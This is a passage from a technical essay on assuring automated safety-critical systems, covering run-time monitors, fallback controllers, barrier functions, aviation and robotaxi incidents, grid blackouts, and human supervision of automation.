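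Waymo's failure to stop for school buses, which also led to a recall, shows another way this can happen. Driving past a stopped bus usually hurts nobody, so a crash rate doesn't include it. It is also hard to tell from the number of miles how often a child was in danger. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles, and a child steps into its path in one of every thousand of those encounters. In 271 million miles, that would happen about five times. If the car avoided the child every time, the record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its chance of hitting a child who stepped into its path was below 45 per cent.

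Companies can look for such problems by recording dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, and by counting it per encounter. They also need to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a dangerous plan. If the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, they could all be needless interventions or all be missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that without this detail, even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

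### Blackouts are too rare to count

Grid operators can use the zero-failure rule for common events. If a type of relay responds correctly to 3,000 faults in a row, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it mishandles fewer than one fault in a thousand.

Regional blackouts are rare. To show that a grid will average fewer than one every 50 years, operators would need records of 150 years without one, which is longer than public electricity grids have existed. Fifteen years of records from each of ten grids would add up to 150 years, but combining them would work only if the grids were alike and changed little over that time. Grids differ in their power plants and connections, and many have added large amounts of solar and wind power.

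Littlewood and Strigini point out that a failure record predicts the future only if future conditions resemble those in the record. A storm might cause one blackout by bringing down two lines, while a short circuit might cause another by making distant solar plants shut down. Preventing the first kind may do nothing to prevent the second. Years of operation without such events provide little evidence about how the grid would respond to them. Engineers therefore study measurements from each large disturbance to find out what every plant and relay did, even when they have too few disturbances to estimate a rate.

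## Monitors and fallback controllers

Developers who can neither prove a controller safe nor run it long enough to measure its failure rate can still limit what it does in service by adding a run-time monitor. This simple, separately assured device switches control to a fallback controller when the main controller brings the machine close to a safety boundary. The strongest evidence then has to cover the monitor and the fallback, which are usually much simpler than the main controller.

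### The simplex architecture

*GURU* (2026) traces the best-known design of this kind, the simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha. It runs an unproven controller, which may be a neural network, alongside a safety controller that is simple enough to verify and may only brake to a stop. A switch passes on the unproven controller's commands until the monitor detects that the system is near the safety boundary, then passes on the safety controller's instead.

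According to *Certified Control* (2021), designers first define a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and then a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the safety controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor must switch to the safety controller before the machine leaves the recovery region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) shows why the smaller region is necessary with the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still in the safe region, but it would need about 125 metres to stop, even with good brakes on dry asphalt.

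The proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the safety controller, so it holds whatever the unproven controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the unproven controller. This helps considerably if a company retrains its network every few weeks.

The monitor needs information about where the machine is and what is around it. Suppose a car's neural network labels a pedestrian as a plastic bag. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the same network, it will let the car drive on. The monitor needs a different source, such as a simple program that checks the lidar signal for anything solid in the lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends this kind of variety instead of duplicate copies of the same component. A simple check will also make the car brake unnecessarily for some plastic bags. A variant called Neural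 Simplex reduces unnecessary fallbacks by letting the safety controller send some information to the unproven controller.

For some machines, nobody has a good backup controller that is simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the backup's plans during operation. Before accepting a command from the main controller, the monitor calculates what would happen if the backup took over right after it. If the backup's plan would end safely, the monitor accepts the command and stores the plan. If not, the machine carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations with this monitor, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor having an accurate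 model of how the aircraft moves.

### Tightening the limit gradually

A simplex switch leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely, which in a car could mean sudden full braking. Barrier functions restrict the controller more and more as the boundary approaches. Let h be the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. The controller may do anything that satisfies

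dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate of change of the margin and α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a small one may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the margin always shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) proves a more general version, in which any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.

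Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle, is travelling at speed v and can brake at b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2b).

If the car accelerates at a (negative when it brakes), the margin changes at the rate −v − va/b. Substituting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at b = 8 m/s². With α at 0.5 per second, the limit depends on the distance to the obstacle.

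| Distance | Margin h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 4 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | Hold its speed |
| 45 m | 20 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 8 m/s² |

A small program then picks the permitted acceleration closest to the controller's output. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies this method to adaptive cruise control, including cases where the car ahead changes speed. The constant α determines how early the program intervenes. If α is 2, the car may hold 20 m/s until it is 35 metres from the obstacle. With a very large α, the rule behaves almost like a simplex switch.

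The rule never requires braking harder than b, so a car that can brake at b can always obey it. On a wet road, b might be only 4 m/s². If a simplex monitor were still set for 8 m/s² and triggered braking only 25 metres from an obstacle, a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit it at about 51 km/h. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the car would cover 10 metres in that time, which designers have to subtract from the margin. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) deals with cars that have such a lag.

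### Flying with an uncertified component

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, sets out this arrangement for aircraft. The first edition, in 2017, covered only unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. The standard calls the unproven part a complex function. The manufacturer builds a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex function, and checks the data the monitor relies on.

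A monitor and a recovery function might allow a learned component to fly without meeting the strictest requirements itself. Suppose a neural network controls a small cargo aircraft, and a wrong command close to the ground would be catastrophic. On its own, the network would have to meet design assurance level A, which nobody knows how to do. If a monitor and a recovery function were developed to level A instead, a wrong command would cause only an unnecessary or badly timed recovery. If the regulator classified this as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one, level C might be enough for the network.

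If the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or recovery function fails once in a million times that the aircraft needs it, the aircraft will crash from this cause once in a billion hours, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. A shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that both the network and the monitor use, would make this calculation invalid, as with the two airspeed channels described earlier.

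The network still has to be reasonably reliable. If it gave a dangerous command every minute, the same monitor and recovery function would fail about once every 17,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat run-time assurance as additional protection, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller, but they also call it a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes it as a practical complement to testing and proof when complete verification isn't feasible.

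### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

The best evidence that such a monitor can work in service comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is conventional software, and it monitors a human pilot rather than an AI. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses to crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground.

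Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began recovering now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the last chance to recover is about to pass, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. An FAA-sponsored report by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, lists the three rules behind the design as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. The first two take priority over the third, so the designers accept that Auto GCAS will not prevent some crashes when doing so would disturb normal flight or create new dangers.

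In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 rolled into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over as the instructor called for the third time, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

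Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, possibly because its count is older. It also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a recovery while the pilot is unconscious is much stronger evidence than most estimates of what a safety system has prevented.

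A nuisance activation is one that happens as designed but isn't needed. LeClair and colleagues expect some of these in military flying, because fighters have to fly low and fast. They report that civilian pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that give too many false alarms, and conclude that a civilian version would have to interfere less than those systems do.

A strong pull-up reduces nuisance activations because it lets the system wait longer. Ignoring the time taken to roll level, the height needed to pull out of a shallow dive is roughly proportional to v²/(n − 1), where v is the speed and n is the load in g. At the same speed, a 2 g pull-up therefore needs four times as much height as a 5 g one. Certified civilian autopilots generally stay below 2 g. But LeClair and colleagues found that a light aircraft may need less g than they had thought if the software can also choose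 between several escape routes.

The team flew an experimental version for 61 hours on 53 flights, using NASA software whose designers intended to follow ASTM F3269. The system caused few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the software. To limit the harm from a faulty command, they propose sending commands through the existing autopilot, which would turn and climb only at its normal rates, and letting the pilot disconnect the system.

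### An emergency landing in Colorado

Auto GCAS needs to control the aircraft for only a few seconds, whereas Garmin Autoland, a conventional emergency system, has to fly it to a runway and land. Autoland chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, and announces the planned landing by radio.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air 200 had just left Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin rapidly lost pressure, as McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

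The pilots were not incapacitated, though. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) adds that there were no passengers. The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test programme, but two conscious pilots could presumably have intervened if it had made a mistake. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. Under the zero-failure rule, it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that Autoland fails less than 95 per cent of the time. The case for trusting Autoland rests on the design and testing that regulators examined before certification.

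### Choosing where to stop

Both aircraft systems had somewhere safe to go and time to get there. An F-16 has clear air above it, and a King Air has fuel to reach a runway. Developers of automated cars have to decide what the equivalent, called the minimal risk condition, should be on a road. Stopping in the lane is quick and needs little working equipment, but on a motorway another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Pulling over avoids that, but the car has to keep moving and detecting obstacles after something has gone wrong.

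On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, to which it responded by pulling over out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them. The robotaxi had been in a safe state while stationary, but its fallback made it move again.

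Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after more kinds of collision. But staying put isn't always right, for example if another driver scrapes a robotaxi on a railway crossing. A car can choose the safer option only if it can identify what it has hit, and a collision may damage the sensors it needs to do so. A possible rule is for the car to stay still after any impact until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or close by, with exceptions for places such as railway crossings.

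### When the whole fleet asks for help

A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds need it at once. On the same day as the Autoland landing in Colorado, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cars typically proceed once they have this advice, but that during the power cut they stopped. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of robotaxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

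Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait 15 minutes. A fleet could operate for years at 15 requests a minute without this problem appearing.

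One car that isn't sure what to do at a junction can reasonably stop, but when many stop they can block traffic, including ambulances and fire engines. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began giving the fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it makes the company depend more on each car judging the junction correctly by itself. How well people can step in when automation asks them to also matters for drivers and pilots.

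### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

In a power grid, the fallback for a single plant is to disconnect. Relays do this when the voltage rises too high, because overvoltage can damage equipment. But if many plants disconnect, the grid can collapse. This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. The relays and plant controllers involved had no learned components.

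Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any net energy. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. At a ratio of one to five, for example, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power. If the plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises and brings other plants closer to their own voltage limits.

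ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, gives the sequence.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants near Granada disconnected | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
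| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current links to France and Morocco were open | |

The N-1 criterion covers one loss at a time, but here each loss made the next more likely, and the first three came within about 20 seconds.

Spain had left very little room between normal operation and disconnection. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that its rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected below even that limit, and others disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Both were in effect nuisance activations. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, many wind and solar plants reach the grid through shared substations, so in some cases a single overvoltage relay disconnected a substation and cut off several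 plants.

ENTSO-E found several causes, of which the protective settings were only one. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but grid staff had to connect them by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Measures that Spanish and French operators had just taken to calm oscillations in the grid had also raised the voltage.

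The grid's emergency fallback didn't help. When generation is lost and frequency falls, automatic relays disconnect customers to restore the balance. The relays worked as designed on 28 April, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can make overvoltage worse, because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Power Magazine reports that, according to simulations for the expert panel, more reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia (the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators) would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

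The panel recommended checking plants' protection settings, connecting shunt reactors automatically and preparing emergency plans for rapid voltage changes. Correct settings may not be enough to prevent a collapse. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) simulates a different grid, with 2,000 buses and protection settings taken from published standards, and the disconnections still lead to a collapse. The panel therefore also wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible. Plants that do this help hold the voltage down while they are connected, so fewer plants should have to disconnect.

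## People who supervise the automation

Spanish grid staff had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and they had about 20 seconds left to do it once wind and solar plants began to disconnect. A driver using driver assistance and a pilot flying on autopilot are in a similar position, because each watches a machine do the work and has to step in when it fails. A supervisor must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it before the harm happens.

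### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of these steps come from driving simulators. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, let drivers use a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway, then asked them to take over because of an obstacle ahead. Drivers with seven seconds' warning began to brake or steer after about three seconds. Those with five seconds' warning reacted after about two, but they checked their mirrors less and braked hard more often.

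Understanding the traffic situation takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to steer steadily again.

| What the driver does | Rough time needed |
|---|---|
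| Looks back at the road | Half a second to one second |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1 to 1.5 seconds |
| First brakes or steers | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Knows where the other cars are | 7 seconds |
| Can judge how fast they are moving | 20 seconds |
| Steers steadily | 35 to 40 seconds |

Drivers act before they understand the situation in an emergency, but they take longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph with no hazard ahead. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 for those reading. The slowest person took nearly 26 seconds, by which time the car had travelled about 800 metres. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to give its driver at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself, which would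 have been enough for most of these people but not for the slowest.

All the drivers were in an experiment and knew that a request to take over might come. A driver who has gone months without one could easily be slower.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem gets worse as machines improve. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and people now get less practice at them.

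She argued that manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy when taking over. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Someone running a process by hand also knows its current state, but a person called in during an emergency has to work it out from nothing. Finally, she argued that people are bad at watching for rare events. Wartime research on radar operators had led to experiments in which even motivated observers missed more signals after about half an hour.

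An alarm can monitor the system in an operator's place, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Simulator practice helps operators handle known faults, but engineers can't simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. Companies have a reason to resist this investment, since they often buy automation to save on skilled labour.

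### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its automation had no learned component. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes and their readings no longer agreed. The flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law and no longer protected the aircraft against a stall.

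The final report by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, shows that the crew noticed the problem quickly. One pilot took the controls at once, and 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other said that they had lost the airspeed readings. The procedure for this fault relied on holding a suitable nose angle and engine power, but neither pilot called for it. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

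Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began sounding continuously. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot kept pulling back. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, which sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall had become much deeper. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle they could not trigger the warning. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. It therefore seemed that pulling back had stopped the warning and that lowering the nose had restarted it.

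The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

BEA concluded that the crew "never understood that they were stalling". The co-pilots had received no in-flight training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent but displayed no message about it, and guidance bars that disappeared and reappeared may have encouraged the crew to keep climbing. The loss of airspeed readings had been graded "major" in severity on the assumption that pilots would control the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS. BEA pointed out that if a crew loses its grasp of the situation at the start, control and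 diagnosis fail together, so they are not independent safeguards.

A lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The appeal court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. It fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. Both had blamed pilot error, and both said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported.

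### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself. The person supervising it was watching a video on her phone, unlike the crew of flight 447, who were alert and trying to help.

The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop. But the perception software kept reclassifying her, partly because Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, as *Blind Spot* also describes. It therefore treated her as a newly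 seen object and did not register that she was steadily crossing into the car's lane.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms had been causing violent manoeuvres. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. The engineers had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while the computer was driving. The person at the wheel was supposed to intervene when the automation did not brake in time.

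At a little over 40 mph, the car would cover about 22 metres in 1.2 seconds. By rough arithmetic, immediate braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to around 15 mph, but with the delay it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A learned component probably did the labelling, but people wrote the rules that discarded the history and delayed the brakes.

Uber's safety driver looked up about a second before impact, too late even for the fairly quick reference driver in UN Regulation 157, who needs 1.15 seconds to start braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about complacency. Uber recorded its safety drivers on camera but seldom checked the recordings. Fortune (2019)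 reported that the company had no formal safety plan and that, less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber was assessing its own fix, but the claim fits the timing, since the sensors had detected Herzberg well before then.

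### The alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, staff at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had about an hour to prevent a blackout but didn't know they needed to act. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the joint American and Canadian task force that investigated it, describes the sequence of events.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working |
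| 15:05 | A major line touched a tree and disconnected |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restarted a failed server but did not confirm with the control room that alarms worked |
| 15:32 | A second line touched a tree and disconnected |
| 15:41 | A third line did the same |
| 15:42 | An operator told computer staff that something was wrong with the system |
| 16:05 | Another major line disconnected, and the failure spread beyond local control |

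The alarm program was conventional software. Two of its processes had tried to change the same data at the same time, which put the program into an endless loop. It produced no error message for the control room, and the operators' screens still showed a grid, so the lack of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong. Callers from other companies and power stations reported odd voltages and lines tripping, but the operators gave these calls too little weight because their own system showed no alarms.

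The regional coordinator should also have caught the problem, but an analyst had switched off its state estimator's automatic runs to correct an error and then forgotten to switch them back on. For much of the afternoon, neither control room had a reliable warning.

Once the last of those lines failed, the blackout spread in minutes and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The task force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the blackout. Operators would have found it hard to order that on a warm afternoon when their screens showed no emergency.

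Engineers can detect this kind of silent failure with a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm program sends every few seconds to a separate device. The device sounds if the signal stops, so operators can tell whether an empty alarm list means that nothing is wrong or that the alarm program has stopped checking.

### What supervisors add

Accident reports are a biased sample because they rarely cover the occasions when a person prevented an accident. One Lion Air crew, for example, worked out how to stop MCAS the day before the airline's crash. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice before flight 447 and landed safely, though BEA found that they had repeatedly not applied the procedure either. People can respond to faults that no designer foresaw, but a run-time monitor can only protect boundaries that its designers defined.

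Supervision is most promising when supervisors have minutes to act, have information that doesn't come from the failing machine, and practice regularly. Grid control rooms can often meet these conditions, but a driver with two seconds to act can't.

Better automation can also make the people supervising it less attentive, which cancels out part of the benefit. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver catches 999 in 1,000. A crash then happens every 100,000 miles on average. The developer then improves the software until it makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles. If the driver, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only nine in ten, crashes are as frequent as before, even though the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes. Nobody knows how fast attention really declines, so actual systems may do much better than this, or worse.

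### Tesla's warnings in fog and glare

NHTSA is examining whether Tesla warns its drivers in time for them to intervene. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, and fog, dust or low sun can impair them. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an inquiry begun in 2024 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

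NHTSA found that Tesla's "self-driving" feature failed to detect poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports. In several crashes, the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes, according to the Associated Press (2026). But NHTSA said failures happened both before and after updates, and Tesla acknowledged that gaps in its data may have left some crashes uncounted.

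The timing of such a warning matters more than its volume. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, a car at 90 km/h reaches an obstacle 2.4 seconds after it comes into view. A distracted driver needs about that long just to touch the brakes. To be useful, the warning has to come when visibility falls, before any obstacle comes into view.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the 3.2 million cars drove in fog or glare, or how often a warning came in time, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The crashes can still reveal a defect if the same fault appears in each. The analysis was apparently still open in October 2026.

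In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. It began with 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, cars entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. A year later, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) mentioned the inquiry without reporting an outcome. These mistakes are hard to supervise for a different reason, which is that a car about to run a red light may look like one about to stop until the last moment. A driver could always brake early, but would then get little use from the system.

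A report that a car crashed with its automation switched on doesn't establish who caused the crash. A Tesla in Texas hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). NHTSA was also investigating (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In October 2026, another Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Its driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends. If his account is right, a system meant to keep him attentive also failed.

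### Watching the driver

Carmakers use two main methods to check that a driver is paying attention. A sensor in the steering column can detect the slight force of a hand on the wheel, but a driver can keep a hand there while reading a text message. A camera can instead track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the automation for a while.

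European rules require new cars to warn drivers who look away for 3.5 seconds, typically down at a phone, at speeds above 50 km/h. At 100 km/h a car covers nearly 100 metres in that time. A shorter limit would catch more distraction but would also annoy drivers who were checking a mirror or a road sign, and annoyed drivers look for ways to defeat the system. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and judged 11 poor and one acceptable.

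Even a perfect eye tracker cannot measure what people expect to happen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 volunteers supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary vehicle or a large bag that it would not avoid. Twenty-one people hit the object while looking at it, and many had apparently assumed that the car would avoid it. Reminders to keep eyes on the road and hands on the wheel did not solve the problem, and the researchers concluded that drivers need to understand that they are the ones in control.

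### Advice from a distance

Driverless cars have no driver to monitor them, but their companies employ remote staff who can help. In remote assistance, the car stops or slows and sends a worker a question, such as whether it may pass a lorry blocking the lane. The worker looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, while the car's software still does the driving. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes directly, as in the five Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead found.

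Remote driving depends on the connection much more than remote advice does, because a car that has only asked for advice can wait for the answer. A remote driver always sees the car slightly behind where it is. At 30 mph, the car moves almost 7 metres during a half-second delay. If the connection fails during remote driving, the car needs a fallback within moments.

Assistance also has limits as a safeguard. The car has to detect that it needs help, and it won't request any if its network classifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag with high confidence. The worker joins without knowing what happened beforehand, the problem Bainbridge described, and sees only what the cameras show. If a car stops as a precaution and sends a query about whether a school bus's red lights are flashing, a worker who misses the lights can cause the car to pass the bus illegally.

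Staffing depends on how often the cars need help. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its robotaxis were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, one worker could in theory serve about 33 cars if no two needed help at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars requested help at once and a backlog built up.

### AI advice in the control room

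Grid operators receive advice too, and some of it may soon come from language models. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes eGridGPT, which would help control-room staff interpret alarms and choose actions. It would work with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. The report, written for an American government laboratory, calls for testing, validation and human oversight, partly because language models can invent plausible answers. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), the laboratory, since renamed NLR, presented an alarm tool that asks the operator for a yes or no before each action.

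A person who answers a yes-or-no question before the tool acts is formally in charge, but their actual control depends on what they can check in the time available. An operator who sees only "Disconnect line 1?" will probably learn to press yes if the tool has been right for months. An operator who also sees the predicted flow on every remaining line, calculated by a separate program, has a basis for rejecting the proposal. Like a run-time monitor, that program needs its own source of data.

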